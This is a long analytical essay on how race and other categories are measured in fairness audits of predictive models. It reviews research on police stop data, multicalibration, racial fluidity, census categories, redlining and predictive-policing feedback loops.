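California has written this choice of measure into law. A 2015 act required every police agency in the state to report its stops by 2023, including each officer's perception of the person's race and gender (PPIC, *Racial disparities in law enforcement stops*). Under the California Legislature's *AB1518* (2017), officers must base the entry on their own observation and may not ask the person. The state's official tables for 2026 cover 5,065,428 stops (RIPA Board, 2026). The RIPA Board (2023) found that officers searched 20.1 percent of the people they perceived as Black, a higher rate than for any other racial or ethnic group. They searched Black 15- to 17-year-olds at nearly six times the rate of white teenagers of the same age.

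*Withrow Original Analysis of CA Stop Data*, hosted by the California police association PORAC, objects that officers record their perception only after the stop has begun, and concludes that nobody can allege racial profiling from these data. The objection holds for the decision to stop a car, since an officer following from behind may not have seen the driver. It is much weaker for the decision to search, because by then the officer has seen the person whose race goes on the form. Each decision therefore has to be judged against what the officer perceived when making it. The officer whose conduct is under review also fills in the form, and could enter a different race after a questionable search.

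The choice of measure matters more for some groups than for others. *Use of race, ethnicity, and ancestry data in health research* reports that in one large American health survey, observers agreed with 98 percent of people who called themselves white and 96 percent who called themselves Black, but only 35 percent of Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders. *Self-identified Race and Ethnicity and How this is Perceived* uses a 2016 survey of 23,010 American prisoners, who gave both their own race and the race they thought others would assign them. The answers differed for 12 percent of white prisoners, 16 percent of Black prisoners and 63 percent of Latino prisoners. An auditor will therefore often get similar results from any of the measures when comparing Black and white Americans, but may not when comparing Latino and white Americans.

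Extra measures also make it easier for a researcher to pick a convenient answer. Hanna and colleagues cite a comparison of five ways of sorting Americans by race, in which each led to a different conclusion about inequality. An auditor who sees all five results before choosing a measure could report whichever gap suits the client, so the auditor has to choose the measure and justify it before seeing the results.

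This approach makes reification as mistake less likely, because it is hard to see three race columns that disagree and still take race for a single fact about the body. But most of the columns use the standard categories, so the method records those categories from several viewpoints without replacing them. Phenotype is the exception, and Hanna and colleagues are wary of it. They recall the history of physiognomy, which claimed to read character from faces, and warn against equating race with appearance. Regulators can easily use the approach, as California does.

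### Measuring places and institutions

Another proposal is to stop looking for the cause of a disparity in the person's row of the table at all. Tang, London and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*, argue that fairness researchers concentrate on discrimination by race and sex and overlook the conditions in which people live. They call these conditions social determinants, and a variable must meet three requirements to count as one:

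- It describes a context, such as a neighbourhood or an institution, so that everyone in that context has the same value.
- It differs between contexts largely because of social forces, such as how a government distributes money.
- If it is an average or total over people, nobody drew the boundaries around those people according to the trait it measures.

School funding per pupil in a zip code meets all three conditions. An applicant's race fails the first because it describes a person. A zip code on its own fails the second because it is only a label. Tang and colleagues point out that a government can improve a school's funding but not a zip code. The racial make-up of a district on the old federal redlining maps, which marked areas as bad risks for mortgages, fails the third because the mapmakers drew the districts partly by residents' race.

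Tang and colleagues use a model of college admissions to show what can go wrong when an institution considers only group membership. Applicants come from a rich region, where students are better prepared on average, and a poor one. Minority applicants are concentrated in the poor region, but within each region preparation doesn't depend on race. The college reserves a share of places for minority applicants that is at least as large as their share of all applicants.

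Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants belong to the minority and the college reserves 30 of its 100 places for them. It then admits 15 percent of minority applicants and 8.75 percent of the others. Their formula matches a college that fills each group's places from both regions in proportion to the applicants there. A majority student in the poor region must then be in the top 8.75 percent of that region, while a minority student in the rich region need only be in the top 15 percent of hers. The majority student can avoid the higher cut-off only if there is some score that rich-region students exceed at least 1.7 times as often as poor-region students (15 divided by 8.75). The more equal the regions are, the less likely such a score is to exist, and the more likely the quota is to put poor majority students at a disadvantage.

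The paradox depends on the college setting a separate cut-off for each region. If it used one cut-off for each racial group, the majority cut-off would never be the lower one, however unequal the regions were. The assumption that race makes no difference within a region is also doubtful, since Chetty and colleagues found a gap in upward mobility between Black and white children even on the same block. That gap is in later income, not school results, but it suggests that a region's conditions don't fully explain racial gaps. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they left out discrimination within regions and schools.

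Their evidence from real data is mostly descriptive. They divided areas of California by a standard deprivation index and found that African American women's median income was $38,000 a year in the least deprived areas, $23,800 in the middle ones and $18,800 in the most deprived. Race and sex are the same throughout, so they can't explain the difference. But the index ranks areas by socio-economic disadvantage, so lower incomes in the more deprived areas are close to what it measures.

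Tang and colleagues' study of breast cancer screening is more useful. They examined about 54,000 mammography records from an American hospital network that gave the same screening advice everywhere. White women in poor areas had their first screening on average more than three years later than white women in rich areas. In a simulation, 10,000 screenings in the poor region detected 1,367 cancers early when women came at the ages usual there. When they came at the ages usual in the rich region, the screenings detected 1,461 early, about 7 percent more. Tang and colleagues don't claim that the areas caused the delay, and women in poor areas may differ in other ways. An audit by race and sex would still have missed the gap, because both groups are white women.

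They propose a counterpart to demographic parity, which compares predictions across levels of a social determinant S:

P(Ŷ=1 | S=s) = P(Ŷ=1 | S=s′).

Replacing A with S leaves the algebra unchanged, but it changes the remedy that a gap suggests. An official who finds that a model gives poor scores to people from areas with badly funded schools can fund the schools, and nobody will mistake school funding for a natural trait of the pupils. Of the rebuilt categories, this one comes closest to avoiding reification as mistake. However, Tang and colleagues define race as an "intrinsic attribute of the individual", which is the description that Hanna and colleagues reject. An analyst who follows Tang and colleagues' definitions would have a better account of neighbourhoods but keep the old account of race.

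The substitution also hides discrimination between neighbours. Two applicants on the same street, one Black and one white, have the same value of every area variable, so an audit by S alone could not detect a loan officer who turned down only the Black applicant. A public agency could still use the method easily. It could direct money by an area index without classifying anyone by race, which would avoid the practice the Justice Department objects to. The method would help an individual less, because living in a deprived area is not a protected characteristic under federal civil rights law.

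### A separate analysis for each kind of discrimination

Most fairness formulas accept any column as the protected attribute A, so an engineer can make a program written to check for racism check for sexism by changing one setting. Angelina Wang (2025) argues in *Identities are not Interchangeable* that anyone who does this should have to justify it. Her example is a well-known benchmark of test sentences for language models. Its developers collected common stereotypes and, to make the set larger, applied every stereotype to every group. The claim that women should not work in science thus became a claim that Asians should not work in science, which few prejudiced people believe.

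Some of the differences she lists affect how an auditor should count people. Counting someone who is Black and white in both groups might be informative, but counting a non-binary person as both a man and a woman misdescribes that person. Age changes predictably, while a person's race can depend on the country they are in. American neighbourhoods are often segregated by race but not by sex, so a method that relies on segregation, such as Benthall and Haynes's, suits only some kinds of discrimination. The decision being tested also matters. One popular evaluation of language models checks for age and sex discrimination in both loan approvals and dating, though most people think such preferences are acceptable in dating.

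She gives the example of a chatbot that teaches introductory algebra. For gender, a developer might check that the tutor treats students alike. For race, she would make the same check but also consider word problems suited to students' culture and way of speaking, which research suggests can help. For age, the tutor should suit schoolchildren without talking down to adults. Learning ability probably matters most, and marital status can be ignored. Choosing the groups to fit the setting also keeps their number manageable.

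Wang did not build such a tutor. The best evidence she cites comes from hate speech detection, where methods designed for hatred of a particular group have done better than general ones. That supports her argument for a task in which the abuse itself differs by target, but it is weak evidence about lending, where the outcome is the same loan for everyone. She agrees that general methods often work, and that applying the usual measure of a pay gap to disabled workers can draw attention to a group that researchers have neglected.

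Her approach could also make reification worse. A tutor that gives Black students different word problems must first learn or guess who is Black, and its developer must decide what Black students' culture is, which fixes a more detailed picture of the group than a race column does. A developer could avoid this by asking each student about their interests. Wang asks for an explicit justification but doesn't say what would be enough, so a careless developer could meet the requirement with a stereotype.

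American courts, however, already reason much as she does. They apply their strictest test when a government classifies people by race and a more lenient one when it classifies them by sex, so a public agency has more freedom to use sex than race in an algorithm. The main federal law on age discrimination at work protects people over 40, so an audit that compares people above and below 60 is a poor check for compliance with it.

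### Protecting many overlapping groups

A short list of groups can hide errors in the combinations it leaves out. Suppose a lender assigns each of 400 applicants a 30 percent risk of default, with 100 applicants in each combination of race and sex. The table shows how many default.

| | Women | Men | Rate for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 40 | 20 | 30% |
| White | 20 | 40 | 30% |
| Rate for both | 30% | 30% | 30% |

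An auditor who checks calibration by race and then by sex will find 30 percent in each group. But the lender has overestimated the risk of Black men and white women, and may be refusing them loans they would repay.

Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed a stronger requirement in 2018, called multicalibration. It starts from a large collection C of groups that may overlap, such as every group that an analyst can define by combining up to three columns. Write f(X) for the model's estimated probability and α for a small tolerance. The model is multicalibrated if, for every group G in C and every score v,

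|P(Y=1 | X in G, f(X)=v) − v| ≤ α.

Among the members of any group who receive a given score, the share with the outcome must be within α of that score. In practice, the requirement doesn't apply to combinations of group and score with very few people.

A developer can reach this state with a program that repeatedly finds a group and a score where the error exceeds α and shifts those people's scores by the size of the error. In the example, it would raise Black women's score from 30 to 40 percent and then correct the other three groups. The process must end because each shift reduces the model's average squared error on the data, which can't fall below zero. The protection therefore improves accuracy on those data, whereas a rule such as demographic parity can reduce it.

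Multicalibration spares the developer from choosing a few official groups, which answers the complaint that auditors copy the census list. It still relies on categories, because the program builds its groups from the available columns. If race is one of those columns, the program can use it to define groups, but otherwise it can't look for errors by race. The clinic deciding whom to scan would pass a race-blind check, although its estimates were wrong for both groups. Multicalibration also takes the outcome Y as given, so a score multicalibrated to arrests reproduces, in every subgroup, whatever pattern of policing produced those arrests.

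Small groups also create a statistical problem. If 50 people share a score of 30 percent and the score is exactly right, chance alone will put the observed rate at least 10 points off about one time in six. An auditor who checks 32 such groups, the number that five yes-or-no columns produce, should expect about five false alarms. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, finds that standard audits often flag noise in small overlapping groups while missing substantial disparities in large ones. He replaces the fixed threshold with a statistical test that adapts to the size of the group, and he calculates the smallest disparity that can be detected with the available data. For disparities smaller than that, an auditor can conclude only that there is too little evidence, not that the model is fair.

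Regulators have handled small groups more crudely. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools but lets auditors leave out any category that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, as Angelina Wang notes. An employer with 19 Native American applicants out of 1,000 need not report how the tool treated those 19.

Judges may be reluctant to consider combinations of categories. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term intersectionality in 1989 partly in response to a case in which a court refused to let Black women combine race and sex in one claim against General Motors. Correcting the errors can also be unlawful. The lender in the example would have to give Black women a higher risk score because they are Black women, which American lending law forbids. A regulator could still use the test to find errors and leave the lender to correct them by collecting better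 information.

### Recording who assigned a label

The least ambitious method keeps the existing categories and adds information about them. Benthall and Haynes advise recording who assigned each racial label, when and in what circumstances, because they view a label as the record of an event in which somebody looked at a person, or asked a question, and chose from a list. Mickel turned similar advice into a form called CIRCSheets, on which developers explain why they chose their racial categories and how people were assigned to them.

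She gives an example of a mistake the form would prevent. Developers might build a dataset for Australia, the United States and South Africa, which all use the category "Black", and follow the Australian usage, which includes Aboriginal people. If they don't explain this, an American company could mistake the data for a sample of African Americans. The usual categories in the United States place people of Middle Eastern and North African descent under "white", so a developer who relies on those categories can't tell whether a model works badly for that group.

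Such a record from Broward County would have helped analysts judge whether the race labels distorted ProPublica's audit of COMPAS. California's law provides some of this information because it specifies who assigns the label and on what evidence. The PORAC analysis could criticize the timing only because the reporting rules showed when officers formed the perception they recorded.

Documentation addresses reification as mistake more directly than the other methods do, because people are less likely to take a label for a fact of nature when they can see who created it and when. However, it doesn't change the model's predictions, so a defendant's score stays the same, and a judge who sees only the score will never read the documentation. Developers also can't document labels whose history nobody recorded, as is usually the case with old police and hospital files. Documentation is the easiest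 method for a court to use, because lawyers already question how a witness came to know something and could question the sources of a database in the same way.

Whether any of these methods does more good than harm depends on empirical facts. Critics who want fewer racial labels assume that classifying people changes how they see themselves or how others see them. If it doesn't, much of the case against recording race for audits fails. People who distrust predictive models, whether or not the models use race as an input, often assume that the models widen gaps over time, but they might only reproduce existing gaps or even narrow them. And people who want to remove a category from a model, whether because races aren't real or because the law should be colour-blind, need to know whether those who carried the label do better or worse afterwards. Researchers have studied all three questions.

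## Whether being classified changes people and how others see them

In the last step of Benthall and Haynes's cycle of racial formation, unequal outcomes affect how observers judge the race of the next person they meet. If so, going to prison or claiming welfare should sometimes change a person's recorded race, and the race column in a dataset would partly reflect the outcomes analysts use it to explain.

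### Recorded race after prison or welfare

Saperstein and Penner (2012), in *Racial Fluidity and Inequality in the United States*, looked for changes in how interviewers classified people by race, using a long-running survey of Americans born between 1957 and 1965. At the end of almost every interview from 1979 to 1998, the interviewer marked the person as "black", "white" or "other". Interviewers, most of them white women, had no instructions about how to choose. They had just heard about the person's job, income and family, so the researchers could test whether such facts affected the choice.

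The data covered 12,604 people and 160,536 pairs of consecutive classifications. The recorded race changed in 6 percent of the pairs, and about one person in five had at least one change. Careless marking is unlikely to explain all the changes, because interviewers also recorded gender, which changed in only 0.27 percent of pairs.

Saperstein and Penner then estimated how a person's history affected the interviewer's choice of race, holding constant the race recorded in the previous interview. A stay in prison multiplied the odds of being classified as "black" by 1.41 and the odds of "white" by 0.71. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) Receiving welfare multiplied them by 1.19 and 0.88. Graduating from college lowered the odds of "black" and raised the odds of "white".

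These ratios make the changes sound larger than they are. Of the people whom interviewers had marked white, about 0.5 percent were marked black at the next interview. Multiplying those odds by 1.41 gives about 0.7 percent, or two more people in every thousand. More people left the "white" category overall, and most of them were marked "other". Saperstein and Penner describe a married 29-year-old father in an inner city whom the last interviewer had marked white. In their model, he has a 96 percent chance of being marked white at the next interview. That chance falls to 85 percent if he has been in prison, has been unemployed for months, has fallen into poverty and is no longer married.

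Saperstein and Penner also compared how 7,710 people described their own race in 1979 and 2002. Long unemployment roughly doubled the odds of identifying as black in 2002, while the effect of prison was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. They conclude that individual changes of race make the racial hierarchy more stable. If people who do well tend to become white and people who do badly tend to become black, the groups' averages stay far apart.

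### How much of this random error can produce

Kramer, DeFina and Hannon (2016) replied that recording mistakes alone would produce the same pattern. They copied each person's race in 2002 into the column for 1979 and switched 1.6 percent of the copies at random. Nobody's race had changed in these simulated data, yet people who had been poor or unemployed still seemed more likely to become black.

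Gullickson's *Racial Fluidity, Social Status, and Measurement Error* shows how errors in recorded race can create a false link between unemployment and changes in racial classification. He simulated a population of 10,000 in which a tenth belong to a disadvantaged group with 20 percent unemployment, while everyone else has 10 percent. He then made 1 percent of the race entries wrong at each of two dates. As a result, the records show about 100 people moving from the disadvantaged group to the advantaged one. Around 90 of them were always in the advantaged group and had a wrong first entry, so only about 11 percent of the 100 are unemployed. Among people recorded as disadvantaged both times, the figure is 20 percent. A model that holds the first entry constant compares these two sets of people and shows an association between unemployment and being recorded as disadvantaged the second time.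 On average, the simulation produced a false odds ratio of about 1.5.

A fixed-effects model avoids this problem because it compares each person only with themselves at other times. In Gullickson's simulation, random errors made its estimates noisier but did not bias them.

In their reply, *Still Searching for a True Race?*, Saperstein and Penner (2016) objected that Kramer and colleagues had put all the errors in the earlier column. When Saperstein and Penner divided the errors between the two columns, random error produced only about half the measured effect of unemployment or poverty on whether people called themselves black. The correction was fair, but it supported their case much less when they applied it to the interviewers' choices. The table gives their results for the choice of "black", with the estimates converted into odds ratios.

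| Experience | Measured odds ratio | Average odds ratio from random error alone | Simulations with an effect larger than the measured one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long unemployment | 1.38 | 1.39 | 54% |
| Poverty | 1.42 | 1.43 | 61% |
| Prison | 1.38 | 1.35 | 43% |
| Welfare | 1.20 | 1.12 | 14% |

Random error alone could therefore account for nearly all of the apparent effect of prison on whether an interviewer marked someone black. For classification as white, it reproduced 85 to 92 percent of each measured effect. This means the original model could not have separated mistakes from real changes, but it does not prove that the changes were mistakes.

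The fixed-effects results in the same reply are a better guide. After prison, interviewers were 0.3 percentage points more likely to mark a person as black and 0.8 points less likely to mark them as white, and neither change was distinguishable from zero. People's own descriptions changed more. Prison lowered the chance that someone identified as white by 4.7 points, but nearly all of this came from people who at some point reported a Hispanic, American Indian or multiracial origin. Their chance fell by 15 points, compared with 0.7 points for everyone else.

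*Can Incarceration Really Strip People of Racial Privilege?* (Hannon and DeFina, 2016) re-examined an earlier paper by Saperstein and Penner that used the same survey. Of the 620 people interviewed in prison or jail at least once, 61 were classified as white in a smaller share of their interviews there than before, and another 61 in a larger share. Saperstein and Penner replied that in a second survey, of a younger generation, men became more likely to be classified as black after an arrest, even in a fixed-effects model.

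Most of the movement involved people who did not fit the interviewers' list. Saperstein and Penner found that 87 percent of those who reported a Hispanic origin in 1979 had at least one classification that differed from their usual one, compared with 8 percent of everyone else. The list had no Hispanic option, so interviewers switched between "white" and "other". Richard Alba and colleagues, as quoted in the Russell Sage Foundation's *Former Visiting Scholars Saperstein and Alba in American Journal of Sociology*, concluded that non-Hispanic white and Black Americans "exhibit very little fluidity". Gullickson sees the poor list as an opportunity, because if Hispanic people who lose a job move from "white" to "other", researchers learn something about what "white" means to interviewers. That is reasonable, but the evidence is about people near a boundary, not race columns in general.

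Saperstein and Penner's best causal evidence comes from an experiment they ran with the psychologist Jonathan Freeman. People sorted faces as black or white on a computer, and the same face appeared sometimes in a business suit and sometimes in a janitor's coveralls. The clothes affected the answers, and even when people chose "white" for a face above coveralls, their mouse passed closer to the "black" box on the way. Since the experimenters chose the clothes, neither recording errors nor differences between the people pictured can explain this. Signs of status seem to slightly influence how people perceive race, though they seldom change the race an interviewer records unless the person is already hard to classify.

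### Offering people a different box

A category might also change how the people in it see themselves. Arab Americans offer a test of this, because official forms have counted them as white for decades. The first study in *White, or Not Quite?* (Hakim and Branscombe, 2023) used a survey of 1,001 Arab Americans around Detroit. About 65 percent called themselves white and 29 percent chose "other". Muslims had about 2.5 times the odds of Christians of rejecting "white", and people with darker skin or more experience of discrimination were also more likely to reject it. The survey can't show whether discrimination led people to reject the label, because people who already saw themselves as non-white may have been quicker to notice discrimination.

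In the second study, Hakim and Branscombe randomly gave 90 Arab American students one of two online forms. One listed the usual census groups, and the other added a Middle Eastern or North African box. The students then rated how much they identified with Arabs and with Americans, how much Americans respected Arabs, and how much discrimination Arabs faced. They also divided money between their student association and individual prizes. The form made no significant difference to any of the five measures.

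Hakim and Branscombe did find one difference within the groups. Among students who had the extra box, those who identified more strongly as American also felt that Arabs were more respected, while the other students showed no such link. They tested for this only after the main comparison found no difference, and a pattern like this in 90 people could easily be chance. The null result is also weak evidence, since the students came from Arab student associations and already identified with Arab Americans at an average of 6.3 out of 7, so a form had little room to strengthen that identity. The study also can't show the effect of filling in such forms for years, because the students clicked a box only once.

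The students still cared about the label. When asked directly, they rated their annoyance at having no separate box at 6.1 out of 7. One student preferred to tick "white" because it seemed safer, recalling that the American government had interned Japanese Americans during the Second World War. People can object to a category, or choose one for safety, without coming to see themselves differently.

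### Census categories and ethnic conflict

A state that counts its population by group for decades may affect people more than a single form does. Lieberman and Singh (2012) proposed that official ethnic categories help to form the groups that later fight, and so make violence more likely. Other researchers had usually taken the number and size of groups as given.

Lieberman and Singh (2017), in *Census Enumeration and Group Conflict*, tested whether ethnic counting is linked to conflict by classifying more than a thousand census questionnaires from over 150 countries. They treated a census as ethnic if it asked about race, tribe, religion, language, caste or indigenous status. In their supplementary analysis of ethnic war from 1946 to 2005, a country that had counted people this way had between 2.1 and 2.9 times higher odds of a new ethnic war in the following year than one that had not,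 after adjustments for wealth, population, colonial history, political instability and ethnic diversity. New ethnic wars began in only 1.6 percent of the country-years in the data, so these odds ratios correspond to an annual risk of very roughly 2 percent with ethnic counting and a little under 1 percent without it.

The obvious objection is that governments count the divisions that already cause trouble. Lieberman and Singh call this a "chicken-and-egg" problem and admit that states can't invent categories from nothing. But they point out that almost every country in sub-Saharan Africa was ethnically diverse in the late nineteenth century, yet some have no ethnic groups that matter in politics today. They also repeated their analysis with different measures of diversity, and the link with counting held in all 28 estimates, though by a lenient statistical standard.

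Equally diverse countries may still differ in how much their groups distrust each other, and a government may start counting groups because of that distrust. Comparing a country with itself before and after a change in its census would account for any difference that stayed constant. Lieberman and Singh made this comparison for the number of politically important groups, but the effect vanished when Russia, the Soviet Union and China were included. They exclude these countries as extreme cases. That is defensible, since only those three had more than 20 such groups, but the within-country evidence still depends on excluding them.

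In a narrower study, *Hear nothing, see nothing, say nothing*, Strand and Urdal (2014) examined whether countries that publish census data on identity have more low-intensity armed conflict. Publication was associated with a lower risk where political institutions were stable and a higher risk where they were not. Their explanation is that in a country where people vote along ethnic lines, a census that shows one group growing tells the others that they may lose power. This can happen even if nobody thinks the groups are natural, because people are reacting to the published information. A bank that keeps a race column for its own audits publishes nothing comparable, so the census studies bear on national statistics much more than on predictive models.

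### The redlining maps

The redlining maps of the 1930s are a closer parallel to a predictive model. The Home Owners' Loan Corporation, a federal agency, graded neighbourhoods in more than 200 American cities from A to D, partly by residents' race, and marked the D areas in red. Lenders who trusted the grades could have made the low ones come true by refusing loans in those areas.

The economists Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder (2021), in *The Effects of the 1930s HOLC "Redlining" Maps*, compared places just on either side of the border between two grades. In the following decades the lower-graded side had a larger share of Black residents, fewer homeowners and cheaper houses. The gaps grew until about the 1970s, and some remained in 2010. Assessors tended to draw borders where neighbourhoods already differed, so the economists also compared these borders with similar-looking ones where the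 assessors had drawn no line, and still found effects.

Fishback, LaVoice and colleagues (2020) doubt that the maps had such a large effect. *Race, Risk, and the Emergence of Federal Redlining* estimates that racial bias in drawing the maps explains at most 4 to 20 percent of the concentration of Black households in the lowest-graded areas. Most of those households lived there because earlier discrimination had already pushed them into poor neighbourhoods. The agency had also made most of its loans before the maps existed. The two studies address different questions, so both could be right. Assessors might have graded the neighbourhoods accurately by the standards of the time, and lenders might still have widened the gaps by acting on the grades. But showing a large effect would require evidence that lenders used these maps in particular, because other federal officials had their own ways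 of avoiding Black neighbourhoods.

### What readers conclude from a group difference

The redlining studies concern life chances. Other researchers have tested whether people who read about a difference between races come to believe it is inborn.

Phelan, Link and Feldman (2013), in *The Genomic Revolution and Beliefs about Essential Racial Differences*, tested whether news stories about race and genetics affect belief in deep, inborn racial differences. In a national sample of 559 American adults, some read that a genetic risk for heart attacks differed by race, some that race is a social construction, and some that race is a genetic reality. The rest read nothing. People who read the heart attack story believed in such differences more strongly than those who read the social-construction story or nothing. They believed in them about as strongly as those who read that race is a genetic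 reality, although the heart attack story mentioned only one disease.

Brian Donovan, an education researcher, found that pupils who read textbook passages linking inherited diseases to particular races had stronger beliefs in inborn racial differences afterwards than pupils who read the passages without racial labels. In later trials, lessons about how much people vary within every population reduced such beliefs, so the effect of a racial label depends partly on what else the reader learns.

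These experiments support Hanna and colleagues' worry about how doctors interpret racial differences in health. They are less direct evidence about a risk score for defendants, because the heart story included a genetic cause, while a table of arrest rates by race leaves readers to supply their own.

In *Racial Disparities in Incarceration Increase Acceptance of Punitive Policies*, the psychologists Hetey and Eberhardt (2014) tested whether white people are less willing to oppose harsh policies when a larger share of prisoners appears to be Black. They showed 62 white voters in California a video of mug shots in which either 25 or 45 percent of the prisoners were Black, then offered them a petition to soften the state's severe sentencing law. Over half of those who saw the lower share signed, compared with 27 percent of those who saw the higher share. With only about 30 people in each group,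 the true difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 50 points. A second experiment asked 164 white New Yorkers about a petition to end the police practice of stopping and frisking pedestrians. About 33 percent of those who read that 40 percent of prisoners were Black were willing to sign, compared with 12 percent of those who read that 60 percent were.

The result is awkward for people who record race to expose disparities, because it suggests that publicizing a gap can make some readers less willing to close it. It doesn't show that these readers came to believe in inborn racial differences, since people can become more afraid of crime without believing in them. In *The Numbers Don't Speak for Themselves* (2018), Hetey and Eberhardt advise researchers to present the numbers with an explanation of how institutions produced the gap. This extends the case for documenting racial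 labels to the statistics calculated from them.

### Judgements after exposure to AI output

Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested how an algorithm's output affects people's judgement in *How Human–AI Feedback Loops Alter Human Perceptual, Emotional and Social Judgements*, which reports several experiments with 1,401 participants in total. In one task, participants judged whether the faces in a group looked more sad or more happy on average, and they chose "sad" slightly too often. An algorithm trained on their answers chose it considerably more often. New participants who saw the algorithm's answers gradually became more likely to choose "sad" themselves, and the shift was larger than when people saw answers from other people.

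In another experiment, participants looked at pictures of financial managers made by Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from written descriptions. Most of the pictures showed white men, far more than their share of actual financial managers. Participants picked a white man as the likely financial manager in about 32 percent of trials before seeing the pictures and about 38 percent afterwards. A comparison group who saw abstract patterns instead showed no such rise. This is good evidence that a biased model's output can change whom people associate with a job. But the program was not predicting anything about a particular person, and participants could have picked more white men simply because they had come to believe, wrongly, that most financial managers are white men, without believing that white men are naturally suited to finance.

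An experiment on risk scores would need to distinguish those two beliefs. Suppose participants read 40 case files that show the defendant's race and estimate who will be arrested again. One group sees no scores. A second sees scores that are higher on average for Black defendants, as in Broward County, and a third sees the same scores reassigned so that the averages are equal. A fourth sees the unequal scores labelled as a probation officer's ratings, to test whether it matters that scores come from a machine. Afterwards everyone estimates the arrest rates of Black and white people and answers questions about inborn difference like those Phelan and colleagues used.

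If the second group estimated a larger gap in arrest rates but gave the same answers about inborn difference, people would have learned a statistic from the scores without coming to see race as more natural. A larger estimated gap and a stronger belief in inborn difference would together support the critics. The experimenters would need about 400 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a shift of a fifth of a standard deviation. They would also have to question the participants again weeks later, because a judge's beliefs matter only if they last until the next case.

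## How a predictive system can widen a gap over time

A predictive system can widen the gap between two groups even if nobody's beliefs change. If a police department sends patrols wherever it has recorded the most crime, it will record more crime there because officers are present to see it, and it may then send more patrols. This is a feedback loop, in which a model's decisions shape the data it is later trained on. Researchers have studied such loops mostly with mathematics and simulation.

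### Two districts and one crime record

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) represents the crime record as an urn with one ball for each recorded crime, red for district A and black for district B. Each day an officer draws a ball at random, patrols the district of that colour and puts the ball back. If he finds a crime, he adds another ball of the same colour. The record of past crime therefore sets the odds of which district he patrols next.

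The model's assumptions favor the police, because the officer finds crime at each district's true rate and treats everyone alike. The only flaw is that he learns nothing about the district he didn't visit.

Suppose a patrol finds a crime 10 percent of the time in A and 11 percent of the time in B. Patrols in proportion to crime would go to B 52.4 percent of the time (11 out of 21). Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share instead approaches 100 percent in the long run. If x is B's present share of the record, its share of newly found crime is

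0.11x / (0.11x + 0.10(1 − x)).

B's share of the record, x, can settle only where the new share equals x, which happens only when x is 0 or 1. At every value in between, the new share is larger than x, so each batch of patrols pushes B's share up.

The table shows how the loop develops on average for a department that makes 1,000 patrols a month and starts with 100 recorded crimes in each district. One version uses the whole record, and the other uses only the previous month's.

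| Month | Patrols sent to B, using the whole record | Patrols sent to B, using last month's record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 50.8% | 52.4% |
| 3 | 51.4% | 54.8% |
| 4 | 51.9% | 57.1% |
| 11 | 53.9% | 72.2% |
| 101 | 58.8% | over 99.9% |

In the first month, officers patrol both districts equally and find 50 crimes in A and 55 in B, which is exactly the right proportion. The department with the short memory therefore sends the right share of patrols to each district in month 2. It then mistakenly treats the extra crimes it found by sending extra patrols to B as evidence that B needs even more patrols.

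The speed depends heavily on how quickly the department discards old data. B receives 90 percent of patrols after about two years if the department uses only last month's record, but that would take tens of billions of months if it uses the whole record. "Runaway" describes the loop's eventual outcome, which may take far longer to reach than any police software stays in use.

If the two districts have equal crime rates, the loop doesn't shift patrols toward either one on average, but it also doesn't correct an unfair start. Suppose police recorded 75 crimes in A and 25 in B only because they used to patrol A three times as often. The final split of patrols is then random, and on average A still receives three-quarters of them.

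Ensign and colleagues' correction discounts crimes according to how heavily police patrolled the area where they found them. When an officer finds a crime, the department adds it to the model's data with a probability equal to the share of patrols it sends elsewhere. If it sends 900 patrols to A and 100 to B, and both have a 10 percent rate, officers find 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The department keeps a tenth of A's crimes and nine-tenths of B's, which leaves 9 from each. In general, the new entries are proportional to the true rates, however the department splits its patrols. In the original example, B's share settles at 52.4 percent.

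Residents also report crimes whether or not an officer is nearby, which weakens the loop but does not remove it. If reports follow the true rates and count as much as the crimes that patrols find, B's share in the example settles at 53.6 percent, close to the correct figure. With rates of 10 and 30 percent, it settles at 82 percent instead of the correct 75. The distortion is largest where the districts really differ, which is where a department has most reason to use a predictive model.

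### A loop without a race column

This model does not use race, and the department could run the loop without knowing who lives in either district. But if most residents of B are Black and most residents of A are white, a growing share of patrols will go to Black residents. Officers will probably arrest more of them, and scores such as COMPAS are trained to predict arrests.

Deleting the race column can't stop a feedback loop that never used race, and the loop can widen a racial gap even if nobody has mistaken race for a fact of nature. The urn model supports Benthall and Haynes's claim that race-blind systems pass on unequal life chances, but not their claim that using racial categories also does harm. It also supports the defenders of audits, since nobody could show that patrols had moved towards Black residents without data on residents' race, but correcting the loop requires only a log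 of where patrols went.

A critic can reply that the loop still contains reification as mistake, about crime instead of race. The department treats the number of recorded crimes as a property of the district, although its own patrols partly produced that number. Gould made a similar complaint about treating a summary of test scores as a thing inside the head. District boundaries are also fixed categories, and where they follow the lines of segregation, they give the model much of the information that a race column would.

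### Simulated patrols in Oakland and Bogotá

*To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) reports a well-known simulation of PredPol, software that forecasts crime with a method borrowed from the study of earthquake aftershocks. The simulation applied PredPol's published algorithm to drug crimes recorded by police in Oakland, California. PredPol's founders called the software race-neutral because it used only the type, place and time of past crimes.

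To judge the algorithm's results, the researchers needed an estimate of drug crime that didn't come from the police, so they combined a national health survey with a synthetic population, an artificial list of residents that matches Oakland's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but drug arrests were about 200 times as frequent in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was about the same.

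Up to this point the algorithm only reproduced a gap in the records. Lum and Isaac then added feedback by assuming that police would find 20 percent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. The gap between the forecasts for targeted places and those for the rest of the city kept widening. Because Lum and Isaac chose the 20 percent themselves, the exercise shows what follows if extra patrols find extra crime, but not how much extra crime they find.

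One objection is that the survey-based map may be wrong because people don't always use or sell drugs near home. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the researchers' own organisation, replies that about 65 percent of recorded incidents were for possession, and that the feedback result would hold even if the map were wrong. This is right about the feedback, but the claim that the original records were skewed still depends on the map.

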